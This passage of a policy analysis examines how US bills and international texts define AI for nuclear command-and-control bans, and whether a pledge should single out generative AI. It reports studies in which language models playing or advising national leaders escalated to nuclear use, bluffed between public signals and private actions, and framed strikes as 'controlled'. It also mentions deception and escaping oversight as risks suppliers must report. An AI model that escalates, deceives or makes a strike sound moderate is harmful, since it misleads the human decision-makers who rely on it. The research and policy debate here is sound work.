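| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | Weapon functions, validation of orders, executing the president's decisions | AI | "Positive human actions" | Law, but states a policy without a ban |
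| Slotkin bill (S. 4113) | Launch or detonation | AI | Decision stays with the president | Proposal |
| Gillibrand bill (S. 4656) | Selecting nuclear targets; executing a launch or detonation | AI, plus a separate ban on most autonomous weapons | An accountable person able to override the system | Proposal |
| Senate committee text for fiscal 2027, based on Coons–Reed | The decision to initiate a launch or detonation | AI and autonomy | A decision without AI or autonomy; "ultimate human responsibility" for force in general | Proposal, in final negotiations |
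| House text for fiscal 2027 | No nuclear ban reported | Autonomous systems and military AI | Left to a revised Pentagon directive | Proposal, in final negotiations |

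## Do legal definitions of AI separate generative models from older automation?

The relevant legal definitions of AI do not separate generative models from other machine learning. They are less clear about whether a machine that follows handwritten rules counts as AI. A ban on "artificial intelligence" covers only what the law defines as AI, so Congress could ban the use of a language model to launch missiles without banning a relay-based launcher.

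### Which definition the US provisions use

Three Senate bills of 2026 take their definition of AI from 15 U.S.C. 9401, a section of federal law that Congress wrote for a national AI research programme. Two of them are Elissa Slotkin's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), and Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656. (The full text of Slotkin's bill also settles whether the Pentagon could waive her nuclear ban. It could not, because the waiver applies only to autonomous weapons.)

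The third is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June. Its nuclear clause closely resembles the rule in Biden's October 2024 framework. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of removing a human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, including those on starting or stopping nuclear use. The word "outcome" is new and would cover a gradual, unplanned loss of human control.

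Of the three nuclear bans, only Schiff's also covers using AI to inform the president. The definition of AI therefore matters more in his bill than in Slotkin's, whose nuclear ban would not cover a language-model summariser however the bill defined AI, because a summariser does not execute a launch.

Two other provisions do not define AI. The omission causes no problem in the 2023 bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), because the binding clause is about autonomous weapons and uses the Pentagon's definition of those. It is more of a problem in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, whose policy statement applies only to AI. An official would have to use the ordinary meaning of the term or borrow a definition from another law. According to AGORA's copy, Congress welcomed "artificial intelligence and machine learning tools"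 in the section's opening paragraph but mentioned only AI in the policy statement. This difference is a poor argument for excluding machine learning from the policy, since 15 U.S.C. 9401 defines machine learning as an application of AI.

None of these five provisions cites the definition that Congress wrote for the Pentagon in section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019.

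The 2027 defence act's definition of AI won't be known until the negotiators publish their text. Slotkin expected the Senate committee to include her proposal in its draft, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. If the draft included her definition and the negotiators kept it, the new law would also rely on 15 U.S.C. 9401. The committee's nuclear clause names autonomy as well as AI, so it depends less on that definition than her bill does.

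### The two American definitions

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) defines AI, in 15 U.S.C. 9401, as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under this definition, AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to "formulate options for information or action".

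Congress enacted this definition on 1 January 2021. Its first sentence almost repeats an earlier one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces the OECD's wording. Congress left out the OECD's statement that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy.

Section 238(g) is older and looser. When Congress passed it in 2018, the US government had no official definition of AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) explains. Congress told the secretary of defence to produce one within a year and meanwhile supplied its own, for the purposes of that section only. Under it, AI "includes" five things:

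1. a system that works "without significant human oversight" in changing and unpredictable circumstances, or one that learns from experience and gets better as it receives data;
2. a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task";
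5. a system designed to act rationally, including a software agent that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, deciding and acting.

A machine needs to match only one item on this list. In Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Mark Dalton of R Street, a think tank, criticises the definition's breadth. He thinks the fourth item could include basic statistical models and rule-based systems, and notes that Congress never said how much human oversight is "significant". The breadth helped the Pentagon coordinate and fund a wide range of AI projects, but Dalton warns that it causes problems when drafters copy such a definition into regulation, which has to be more precise. He also asks whether language models, which came later, fit the definition well.

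### What the OECD and the EU changed

The OECD revised its definition of AI in 2023, and the European Union adopted nearly the same wording in Article 3(1) of its AI Act in 2024. Under both, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, whereas the American definition still requires "human-defined" objectives.

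The word "content" covers the text and images that generative models produce, but it does not put those models in a separate category, because content is only one example in a list of outputs. A bill before the previous U.S. Congress also included "content", listing it first among the outputs of an AI system, ahead of predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The EU also tried to exclude ordinary software. A recital, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, excludes systems that automatically execute operations under rules "defined solely by natural persons". But the same recital counts logic- and knowledge-based methods as AI when they infer something from encoded knowledge, so an elaborate expert system could qualify even though specialists wrote all its rules. The EU therefore distinguishes systems that infer from systems that only execute rules, and its definition of AI is not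 limited to machine learning.

The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not govern any nuclear system. France, for example, has no duties under it when it writes warning software for its nuclear forces. The Act is useful here only as a model for drafting a pledge.

### The test systems under each definition

The table shows how each definition would apply to the five test systems, leaving aside the EU's military exemption. The entries are interpretations of the texts, since no court appears to have ruled on any of these cases.

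| Test system | 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Section 238(g) | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule launch system | Probably not AI | Arguably AI | Probably not AI | Not AI |
| Statistical radar tracker | AI, on a literal reading | Probably AI | Probably AI | Unclear; depends partly on how engineers set it up |
| Neural image classifier | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Language-model summariser | Almost certainly AI | AI | AI | AI |
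| Multimodal agent | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Nothing in the table separates the non-generative image classifier from the two generative systems. Nearly all the doubtful cases are in the first two rows, which cover the oldest kinds of machine.

### Is a summary a "recommendation"?

15 U.S.C. 9401 lists predictions, recommendations and decisions, and a summary is not obviously any of these. A summary of intelligence reports might mention fuel trucks at three enemy bases and leave the commander to draw a conclusion. If Schiff's bill became law, a Pentagon lawyer who wanted to exclude summarisation tools could point out that the OECD and the EU later added "content" to their definitions, and argue that a definition without the word does not cover generated text.

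This argument would probably fail. The statute covers a system that "can" make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so coverage depends on what the system is able to do, not on any particular output. The model behind the summariser would recommend a course of action if an officer asked for one. A summary is also close to an "option for information", a term in the statute's second sentence.

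Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the U.S. Code prints as a note to the section, supports the wider reading of the definition. The order adopted the statutory definition and then defined generative AI as a "class of AI models", which would make no sense if machines that generate text were not already AI.

By "predictions," Congress presumably meant predictions about the world. Everything a language model writes is a prediction in the engineering sense, because the model works by predicting the next word, but a drafter should not rely on that sense of the term.

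A definition that lists outputs may not cover a summariser restricted to condensing reports, because such a system arguably cannot recommend anything. Yet its choice of which reports to mention first and which to leave out can steer a reader as effectively as open advice. Drafters can cover it by adding "content" to the list of outputs.

The multimodal agent raises a similar but smaller problem. The statute should still apply to it because a person gave it its task, though someone might argue that the intermediate steps it chooses are not "human-defined objectives". The OECD's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" avoids this dispute.

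### Is a fixed-rule launch system AI?

The first sentence of 15 U.S.C. 9401 seems to cover the launcher. It is a machine, people set its objective, and its decision influences the real environment. But on that reading a thermostat is also AI, since it decides when to turn on the heating.

The second sentence probably excludes both of them. The launcher perceives explosions and a dead communication line, but it does not build a model from them or formulate options. It checks whether its conditions hold and, if they do, sends the order. A lawyer on the other side could reply that the second sentence only describes how AI systems usually work, without requiring a machine to work that way to qualify. That reading is possible, but it would make a great deal of ordinary control equipment count as AI, and a court would probably look for a narrower one.

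Section 238(g) is more likely to cover the launcher. The launcher is designed to fire after its commanders are dead, so it works without significant human oversight, and it would do so in the unpredictable circumstances of a nuclear war. Judging whether the country has been attacked is also a cognitive task, which the launcher approximates crudely with a few sensors. The counterargument is that the launcher's own circumstances barely vary, because it responds to the same three inputs in the same way whatever is happening outside. The breadth that Dalton criticises would help to cover the launcher, but no nuclear provision uses the section 238(g) definition.

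The EU's wording gives the clearest answer, but it would not suit a nuclear ban. The recital excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. That makes sense in a law on commercial products, because it avoids regulating every spreadsheet as AI. But a nuclear ban that copied the exclusion would exempt the launcher the Soviet Union built, because people wrote all of its rules.

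In the United States, all three prohibitions in Slotkin's bill, including the one on autonomous weapons, apply to the use of "artificial intelligence". The bill therefore does not forbid a relay-based launcher if the launcher is not AI. Gillibrand's separate ban covers autonomous weapon systems whatever technology they use, so it might still apply.

A ban on AI could also encourage a government that wanted an automatic launcher to keep its sensors simple, because the simpler launcher would avoid the ban. If engineers replaced the launcher's explosion sensors with a neural image classifier, the classifier would be AI under every definition in the table. Biden's order counted any system that operates "in whole or in part" using AI as an AI system, and under that approach the ban would cover the whole launcher.

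### The radar tracker

The radar tracker fits the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401 better than the summariser does. It perceives its surroundings through radar echoes, automatically turns them into a model of where each object is, and predicts where the object is going. Engineers have built such trackers for decades, and many of them would not call them AI.

This could matter under Gillibrand's bill. The U.S. Senate text defines a "high-consequence" application to include any use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications, which is much wider than her ban on using AI to select targets and execute a launch. The definition would bring AI in early warning under the approval process, although the secretary of defence might have some choice, because section 3 does not list nuclear command and control among the categories he must designate. If he did designate it, a routine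 replacement for a radar tracker might need written approval from an under secretary. Some people would welcome the extra check on a warning system, while others would see it as a way to delay useful maintenance. The drafters may not have intended this effect.

Whether a radar tracker counts as AI under the EU's text depends partly on whether its rules come "solely" from people. If engineers wrote its equations and chose every setting by hand, it probably doesn't count. The case for calling it AI is stronger if they tuned some settings on recorded data. Two radar stations could therefore run nearly identical software, with only one counted as using AI.

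### The 2023 definition of generative AI

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 defined generative AI as AI models that imitate "the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce "derived synthetic content", such as images, video, audio and text. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the definition no longer has force, but it is an obvious starting point for a new one.

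Of the five test systems, the order's definition would cover the summariser but not the launcher, the radar tracker or the image classifier. It would cover the multimodal agent if the model that runs it can write text or draw images. Because the order defined a class of models rather than a class of outputs, the agent would be covered even when it produced only a threat score, while an image classifier that produced the same score from the same satellite picture would not.

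The wording is imprecise in places. "Input data" could mean the model's training data or the material a user gives it, and the definition works properly only in the first sense. "Other digital content", the last item in the order's list of examples, could also cover a wide range of outputs. A model that produces artificial missile tracks for a training exercise would seem to count as generative AI, although few people would think of it as a chatbot. Covering such a model might be sensible, given the false alarm of 1979.

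The definition suits a different purpose from a nuclear pledge. One aim of the order was to help Americans tell when content came from AI, so it makes sense there to ask whether a model generates synthetic content. In a warning centre, it matters more whether the information is correct and whether anyone has checked it, and a classifier's false label can do as much damage as a false generated paragraph.

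The same order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). The model had to be able to do a wide range of tasks and pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such a risk included a model evading human control or oversight through deception. Because the definition relied on size and danger, a small language model could have summarised nuclear intelligence without falling under it.

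### Gillibrand's "frontier" models

Gillibrand's S. 4656, which is still before Congress, defines a narrower term. A "frontier artificial intelligence model" is a general-purpose model, a foundation model or another large-scale model that the secretary of defence designates as having significant national security relevance. The secretary bases this designation on the model's scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse.

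This class would probably include the models behind the summariser and the multimodal agent, if the secretary designated them. It would almost certainly leave out the launcher and the tracker. But the test does not depend on whether a model generates content, so a very large model that only classified satellite images could qualify, while a small text generator might not. The bill also does not define "foundation model" or make it quite clear whether the secretary must designate every frontier model or only those in the catch-all category of other large-scale models. The first reading is more plausible, since under the second any foundation model would count as frontier, however modest.

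The narrower term determines which companies have to report problems. A company that supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or "materially concerning" behaviour, which includes deception and unauthorised autonomous action. These duties suit suppliers of large models reasonably well, because such behaviour is a known concern with those models and the developer is often the first to notice it.

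The nuclear clauses do not use the term. Section 3, on approvals, and section 6, which contains the ban, apply to "artificial intelligence" in general. Section 7 covers regulations and briefings, and section 8 lets the secretary request exceptions for autonomous weapons, so neither changes this scope. A small neural network that selected nuclear targets would therefore break the ban just as a frontier model would. Gillibrand had a term for a narrower class of models but chose not to limit the nuclear ban to it.

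### Counting users instead

Congress has also defined a class of AI systems by how they are used rather than by their technology. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, which are those with at least 500 users a year in the department. Systems used only for research or testing do not count.

A rule based on the number of users is easy to apply, because an official can count them without knowing how a model works. But it would work badly for nuclear planning. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that some of the most powerful systems, with the most serious uses, may be available to only a small number of people. The rule would classify a chatbot that helped thousands of staff write emails as major, but not a tool that helped a few dozen officers at Strategic Command prepare options for the president.

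## Should a pledge single out generative AI?

Existing law does not separate generative models from the rest of AI, but a drafter could add a definition that does, as Biden's 2023 executive order did. The benefit to a government depends on which function the pledge covers. A government gives up very little by promising that no machine of any kind will order a launch, since hardly any government admits to wanting such a machine. But no nuclear power could promise that machines won't help inform the decision, because computers have processed warning data for decades. A ban at that earlier stage has to be selective, and a special rule for generative AI makes the most sense there.

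### The case for a specific rule

No official text limits a nuclear pledge to generative AI, and no analyst seems to have published a proposal to do so, though one in a smaller outlet could easily have gone unnoticed. Shanahan comes closest in calling for officials to disclose generative AI in nuclear assessments, but that is not a ban, and he also wants leaders to examine other kinds of AI, such as the computer vision models in the Pentagon's Project Maven.

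The closest published proposal for a ban concerns nuclear power stations. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to forbid generative AI in licensing, because these models often produce false statements and even small errors could compromise safety. Licensing consists largely of reading and writing long documents, so generative AI is the obvious concern there. A warning centre, by contrast, relies on several kinds of software, any of which can be wrong.

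Still, there are four reasonable arguments for a specific rule on weapons.

Generative models produce errors that are hard to see. A faulty radar tracker may show an object that jumps across the screen or vanishes, but a language model that misreads a report usually states the error in the same clear prose as everything else. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists flawed language models among the likely sources of error in nuclear operations. However, other AI systems can also make errors that are hard to see. A neural image classifier might label a reflection "missile launch" with a score of 0.93, and the officer would see the same display as for a real launch.

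A generative language model can also give an officer reasons and respond to objections, while a classifier gives only a label. People may find an argument harder to overrule than a label. Human advisers persuade too, but presidents are used to hearing them disagree. The new danger is that several advisers might consult the same model and bring the president the same mistaken argument, which would look like independent agreement.

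The third argument is that a chatbot comes with the office software, whereas a new warning system goes through years of procurement and testing. Many officers were using such tools informally before the Pentagon bought them. A general promise of human control does not settle whether a planner at Strategic Command may paste a report into a chatbot, but a specific rule could. This is probably the strongest of the four arguments, because it would hold even if generative models made no more mistakes than other software. But it is a clearer argument for an instruction to staff than for a promise to other governments.

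Finally, a narrow ban would not affect existing warning systems, so engineers would not have to argue over whether a twenty-year-old radar tracker counts as AI. But it would also not cover the fixed-rule launch system, the only one of the five test systems designed to start a nuclear war. A narrow ban could therefore supplement a wider rule about launch, but not replace it.

### Payne's crisis simulations

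The best-known experiment on generative AI and nuclear decisions comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear rivals, loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

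In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ if it wanted to bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, described in words without numbers, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only that side was told the change was unintended.

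At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows each model's results as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

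All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

The rules of the game explain some of these alarming figures. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won. The rules therefore rewarded escalation. A short handwritten program that always went one step further than the opponent's last move might also have used nuclear weapons in most games. Payne did not test such a program. He compared the models with each other and with the historical record, so his results can't show that generative AI is more dangerous than classical automation.

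Speaking about war games in general, Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that some are designed to find out whether players will use nuclear weapons, while others need players to use them so that researchers can study how to stop the war afterwards. He added that some people simply like pretending to use them.

The other difficulty is that Payne's models played national leaders, a role that existing pledges already reserve for people. Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." The games provide some evidence that a machine should not choose to launch, but that principle needs no special rule for generative AI.

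The games are more useful as evidence about how models write. In one, GPT-5.2 faced defeat on the last turn and chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A simulated accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. A model that wrote like that for a human president could make a nuclear strike sound moderate. This is only an illustration, since nobody in the experiment read the text and had to decide whether to follow it.

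### Models that give advice

A later experiment is closer to how governments might use these models, because the models recommended a course of action instead of playing the leader. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 short scenarios written by international relations specialists. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, varied which country the model advised and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

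In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If each choice carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include it at least once. Choices in a crisis are not independent, so this comparison is rough, but it shows how much the figure depends on whether answers or games are counted. Payne's scoring rules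 and the leader's role probably explain much of the remaining difference, though the two teams also tested mostly different models.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A fixed-rule program, by contrast, gives the same answer to the same input every time, and so does an ordinary image classifier. This difference is some of the best evidence for treating generative AI separately. However, the researchers used a setting that lets answers vary at random, and they shuffled the order of the options each time. A military user could get more consistent answers by choosing a stricter setting, though the advice could still be bad.

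The advice also depended on which country the models were advising and how the question was worded. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may be sensible, since states' situations differ, but the researchers say they could not judge this with their design. Three of the models became more likely to choose a nuclear option when the researchers added sentences that described the threat as existential and a nuclear strike as a possible response. An aide who drafts the question could therefore affect the answer unintentionally.

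All eight systems were language models, so this experiment does not compare generative AI with other technology either. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier study by Max Lamparth and others in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China war game. That game had no nuclear options, and the study compared the models with people, not with other technology.

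The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that studies of models launching nuclear weapons deserve both scepticism and concern. It considers the danger from AI recommendations just as serious and calls the phrase "decision support" dangerously misleading because language models tend towards escalation and overconfidence. The experiments give this view some support. They suggest that the choice of model and the wording of the question can change the advice, but they do not show that people who receive that advice make worse decisions.

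### Could generative tools help leaders?

Some analysts want more generative AI in nuclear work. Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. He opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions and execution, so his limit depends on what AI is used for rather than on whether it is generative.

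Vaddi told ChinaTalk that in a crisis, a frontier model in the nuclear command system might combine intelligence faster than people can, and perhaps more accurately. A ban on generative AI in warning and planning would give up this benefit. It could also make decisions more dangerous if exhausted staff missed an important report without the model's help.

Neither man offers test results. Supporters of a ban also lack them, because the published experiments do not measure whether officers understand a nuclear crisis better or worse with a language model than without one. In the meantime, it would be reasonable to treat the two proposed uses differently because, unlike a president with ten minutes to decide, an analyst studying escalation in peacetime has time to check the output, ask a second model and consult colleagues.

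Jensen and colleagues' results also complicate Peters's proposal. If one model recommends nuclear threats or use nearly three times as often as another, an analyst who relies on a single model may learn more about that model than about escalation. Payne is enthusiastic about using such simulations for research, but says they need to be calibrated against what is known about human reasoning.

### The case for covering all AI

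US Senators Elissa Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff have supported covering all AI. Their bills would ban "artificial intelligence" from certain nuclear functions, although the functions differ from bill to bill. The UN General Assembly also referred to AI as a whole when it urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on their command systems.

The main reason to draw the pledge's boundary at AI is that systems that learn from data fail differently from systems with handwritten rules. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that machine-learning systems are particularly opaque, which could lead to errors that would be less likely in a rule-based launcher like the Soviet Perimeter system. There is also very little real data on nuclear war to train them on. Both problems affect the neural image classifier as well as the language-model summariser. A rule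 limited to generative AI would cover only the summariser, even though a false label from the classifier could start the chain of events that a false summary later makes worse.

A rule for all AI is also less likely to go out of date. If engineers replaced today's language models with another technique, a ban on generative AI might need a new definition.

Critics object that a rule for all AI would prohibit useful tools, and this is a serious problem for the broadest versions. Examples include the early-warning software that Chris McGuire hopes for and the cybersecurity work that Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described to War on the Rocks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the agency that maintains US warheads uses AI to simulate them and study how they age. A promise to keep AI out of "nuclear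 weapons systems" could stop all of these uses, even though none of them takes a decision away from a person.

The benefits are uneven, though. Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI is less valuable in early warning when the adversary has a small arsenal, because there is less data to process. A better argument against the objection is that it depends on which functions a pledge restricts, not which technology it covers. Slotkin's ban would still allow AI in warning, cybersecurity and warhead simulation, and so would Schiff's, as long as a person stayed in the loop. Gillibrand's ban on using AI to select nuclear targets would probably rule out a real benefit, Vaddi's idea of using AI to identify targets that other weapons had already destroyed.

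Even a broad ban on AI would probably exempt a relay-based launcher. That exemption is hard to defend, since nobody has argued that a country would be safer with relays than with AI.

### Three false alarms

In their 2022 joint statement, the United States, France and the United Kingdom accepted a rule that covers any machine. The US National Security Commission on AI had recommended one a year earlier. History supports a rule this broad well, because machines had produced several dangerous false alarms long before generative AI existed.

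On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

On 3 June 1980, the screens showed incoming missiles again, but the numbers kept changing erratically. A computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent warning data to the command posts. Officers again checked the display against the sensors and found no sign of an attack, but bomber crews had already started their engines.

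On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a few American missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of a launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a computer error and, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, did not report the warning to his superiors. He later said that a real first strike would have involved many more missiles.

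In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working, so officers could use them to expose the error. Petrov had a harder job because the sensor was wrong, and he had to rely largely on his judgement of what an attack would look like. In all three cases, catching the error depended on someone having the time and authority to question the warning. An automatic launcher connected to any of these warning systems could have fired, whether it ran on relays or a language model.

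The 1979 alarm also weakens the claim that only generative AI produces convincing falsehoods. The false attack looked realistic because people had designed the exercise that way.

But these cases predate generative AI, so they show only that older machines were already dangerous, not that generative AI adds no danger. Vaddi says that nuclear states have since worked hard to prevent such accidents and that no single officer is supposed to be left in Petrov's position. If that is right, classical automation is less dangerous now than the old alarms suggest, at least in the United States.

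A language-model summariser could remove the check that worked in 1979 and 1980. If it combined reports from several sensors into one confidently worded paragraph, the officer might not notice that two of the sensors had detected nothing. A statistical tracker that merges radar and satellite data could hide the same disagreement. The sensible protection is to let people see the separate sources, whatever software combines them.

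### Would a leader want an automatic launcher?

A rule covering any machine would matter little if no leader would ever automate a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz tested one possible motive for doing so, which is that an automatic threat may frighten an opponent more than an ordinary one. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless somebody programmed it to.

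British participants were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In both versions of the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, a computer system would launch automatically if it detected such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirmed that Russia had switched the system on.

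The researchers ran the experiment three times:

- In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read about the automatic system thought a Russian nuclear launch was 12.3 percentage points more likely. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat was 20%, against 10.9% for the ordinary threat.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 people read a milder text, which no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision. They still found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was not statistically significant.
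- In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions, in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat, but they put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in both cases.

The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain, because they were more willing to give in to the automatic threat even though they did not think it was more likely to lead to war. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or that they thought an automatic launcher would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The MPs also saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite work suggesting that this is not usually a serious problem.

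The experiment measures how targets react to a threat, not whether any leader wants to make one. It shows a possible but modest incentive to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article about their results, that most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step. They think it would be most tempting for a country that fears losing its leadership in a first strike, fears a rapid conventional defeat, or is already losing on the battlefield.

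The experiment also does not test whether the kind of machine matters. The text for the first study said that Russia's "artificial intelligence systems" would launch the weapon, and the later studies seem to have kept that phrase. British MPs might have reacted differently to a launcher made of relays. But the theory behind the experiment applies to any machine that cannot reverse its decision. A fixed rule may suit nuclear blackmail better than a language model, because a threat is weaker if the machine might respond differently each time. If so, a ban on generative AI alone would miss the technology a blackmailer is most likely to choose.

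AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the opposite view, arguing that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have let AI decide on a launch, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. This is probably true of most leaders most of the time. However, the Soviet Union did build Perimeter, although accounts differ on whether an officer kept the final choice. According to McGuire, Moscow built it because it did not trust its people to fire the weapons when ordered, so even a leader who dislikes giving up power may prefer to leave a launch to a machine rather than a general.

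If the article is right, a ban on automatic launch would do little good but would have almost no downside. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a multilateral agreement to prohibit automated nuclear launch, and each country would also write the ban into its own law. The ban would apply to automation in general, although they consider machine learning riskier than handwritten rules. They admit that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. Limiting the ban to AI, or to generative AI, would make verification even harder. Inspectors would have to determine both whether a person had to approve the launch and what kind of software the launcher used, and governments are very unlikely to show them the code.

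## Can generative AI still be told apart once models handle text, images and sensor data?

Even an inspector allowed to examine the software in a launch or warning system would need a way to tell whether it was generative AI. Checking whether the software writes text or draws pictures worked well when image classifiers and chatbots were separate products. But a multimodal model can both classify images and chat, and engineers now build parts of language models into radar and infrared detectors. Most systems are still easy to classify, but many of the hard cases are in sensing, so they could arise in nuclear warning systems.

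### The textbook distinction

Statisticians distinguished generative from discriminative models long before chatbots existed. Let x be the input, such as an infrared image, and y the label, such as "launch". A discriminative model estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. It learns to tell the labels apart but cannot produce an image.

A generative model estimates the probability of the data. In the older form it estimates p(x|y), how likely the image would be if the label were true, and p(y), how common the label is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the label:

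p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / [sum of p(x|y′) p(y′) over all labels y′]

Suppose a pattern of brightness appears in 60% of missile launches and 5% of harmless flashes, and one flash in a thousand is a launch. The probability that a flash with this pattern is a launch is then 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.04995), or about 1.2%. A discriminative model would estimate this probability directly, without working out how common the pattern is.

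A language model is generative because it estimates the probability of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each token given those before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and the model produces new text by drawing one token after another. A multimodal model works the same way, except that images or sensor readings, converted into numbers it can process, may come before the text.

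*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) traces the comparison between generative and discriminative models back to a 1975 analysis by the statistician Bradley Efron. Later work found that generative models learn faster from few examples, while discriminative models have a lower error once they have enough data. No recordings of real nuclear attacks exist, so an engineer designing a warning system might have good reason to choose a generative method.

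The textbook category of generative models is much wider than what people now call generative AI. It includes naive Bayes, a simple method that spam filters have used for decades. It also includes most statistical radar trackers, because a tracker relies on a model of how objects move and how the radar measures them, which engineers can run forwards to simulate tracks.

Some useful safety tools would also fall into the category. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could search sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to faulty equipment. One natural method is to estimate p(x) for normal readings and flag any very improbable reading. Such a tool is generative in the textbook sense, though it only outputs alarms. It might have helped expose the failed chip behind the false warning of 1980.

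### How a generative model classifies

Suppose someone shows a multimodal model an infrared image and permits three answers: launch, sun glint or fire. The model gives a score to every token that could come next. If each answer is a single token, the software can keep those three scores and ignore the rest. The softmax formula turns the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)]

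| Answer | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.77 |
| Sun glint | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.17 |
| Fire | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 |

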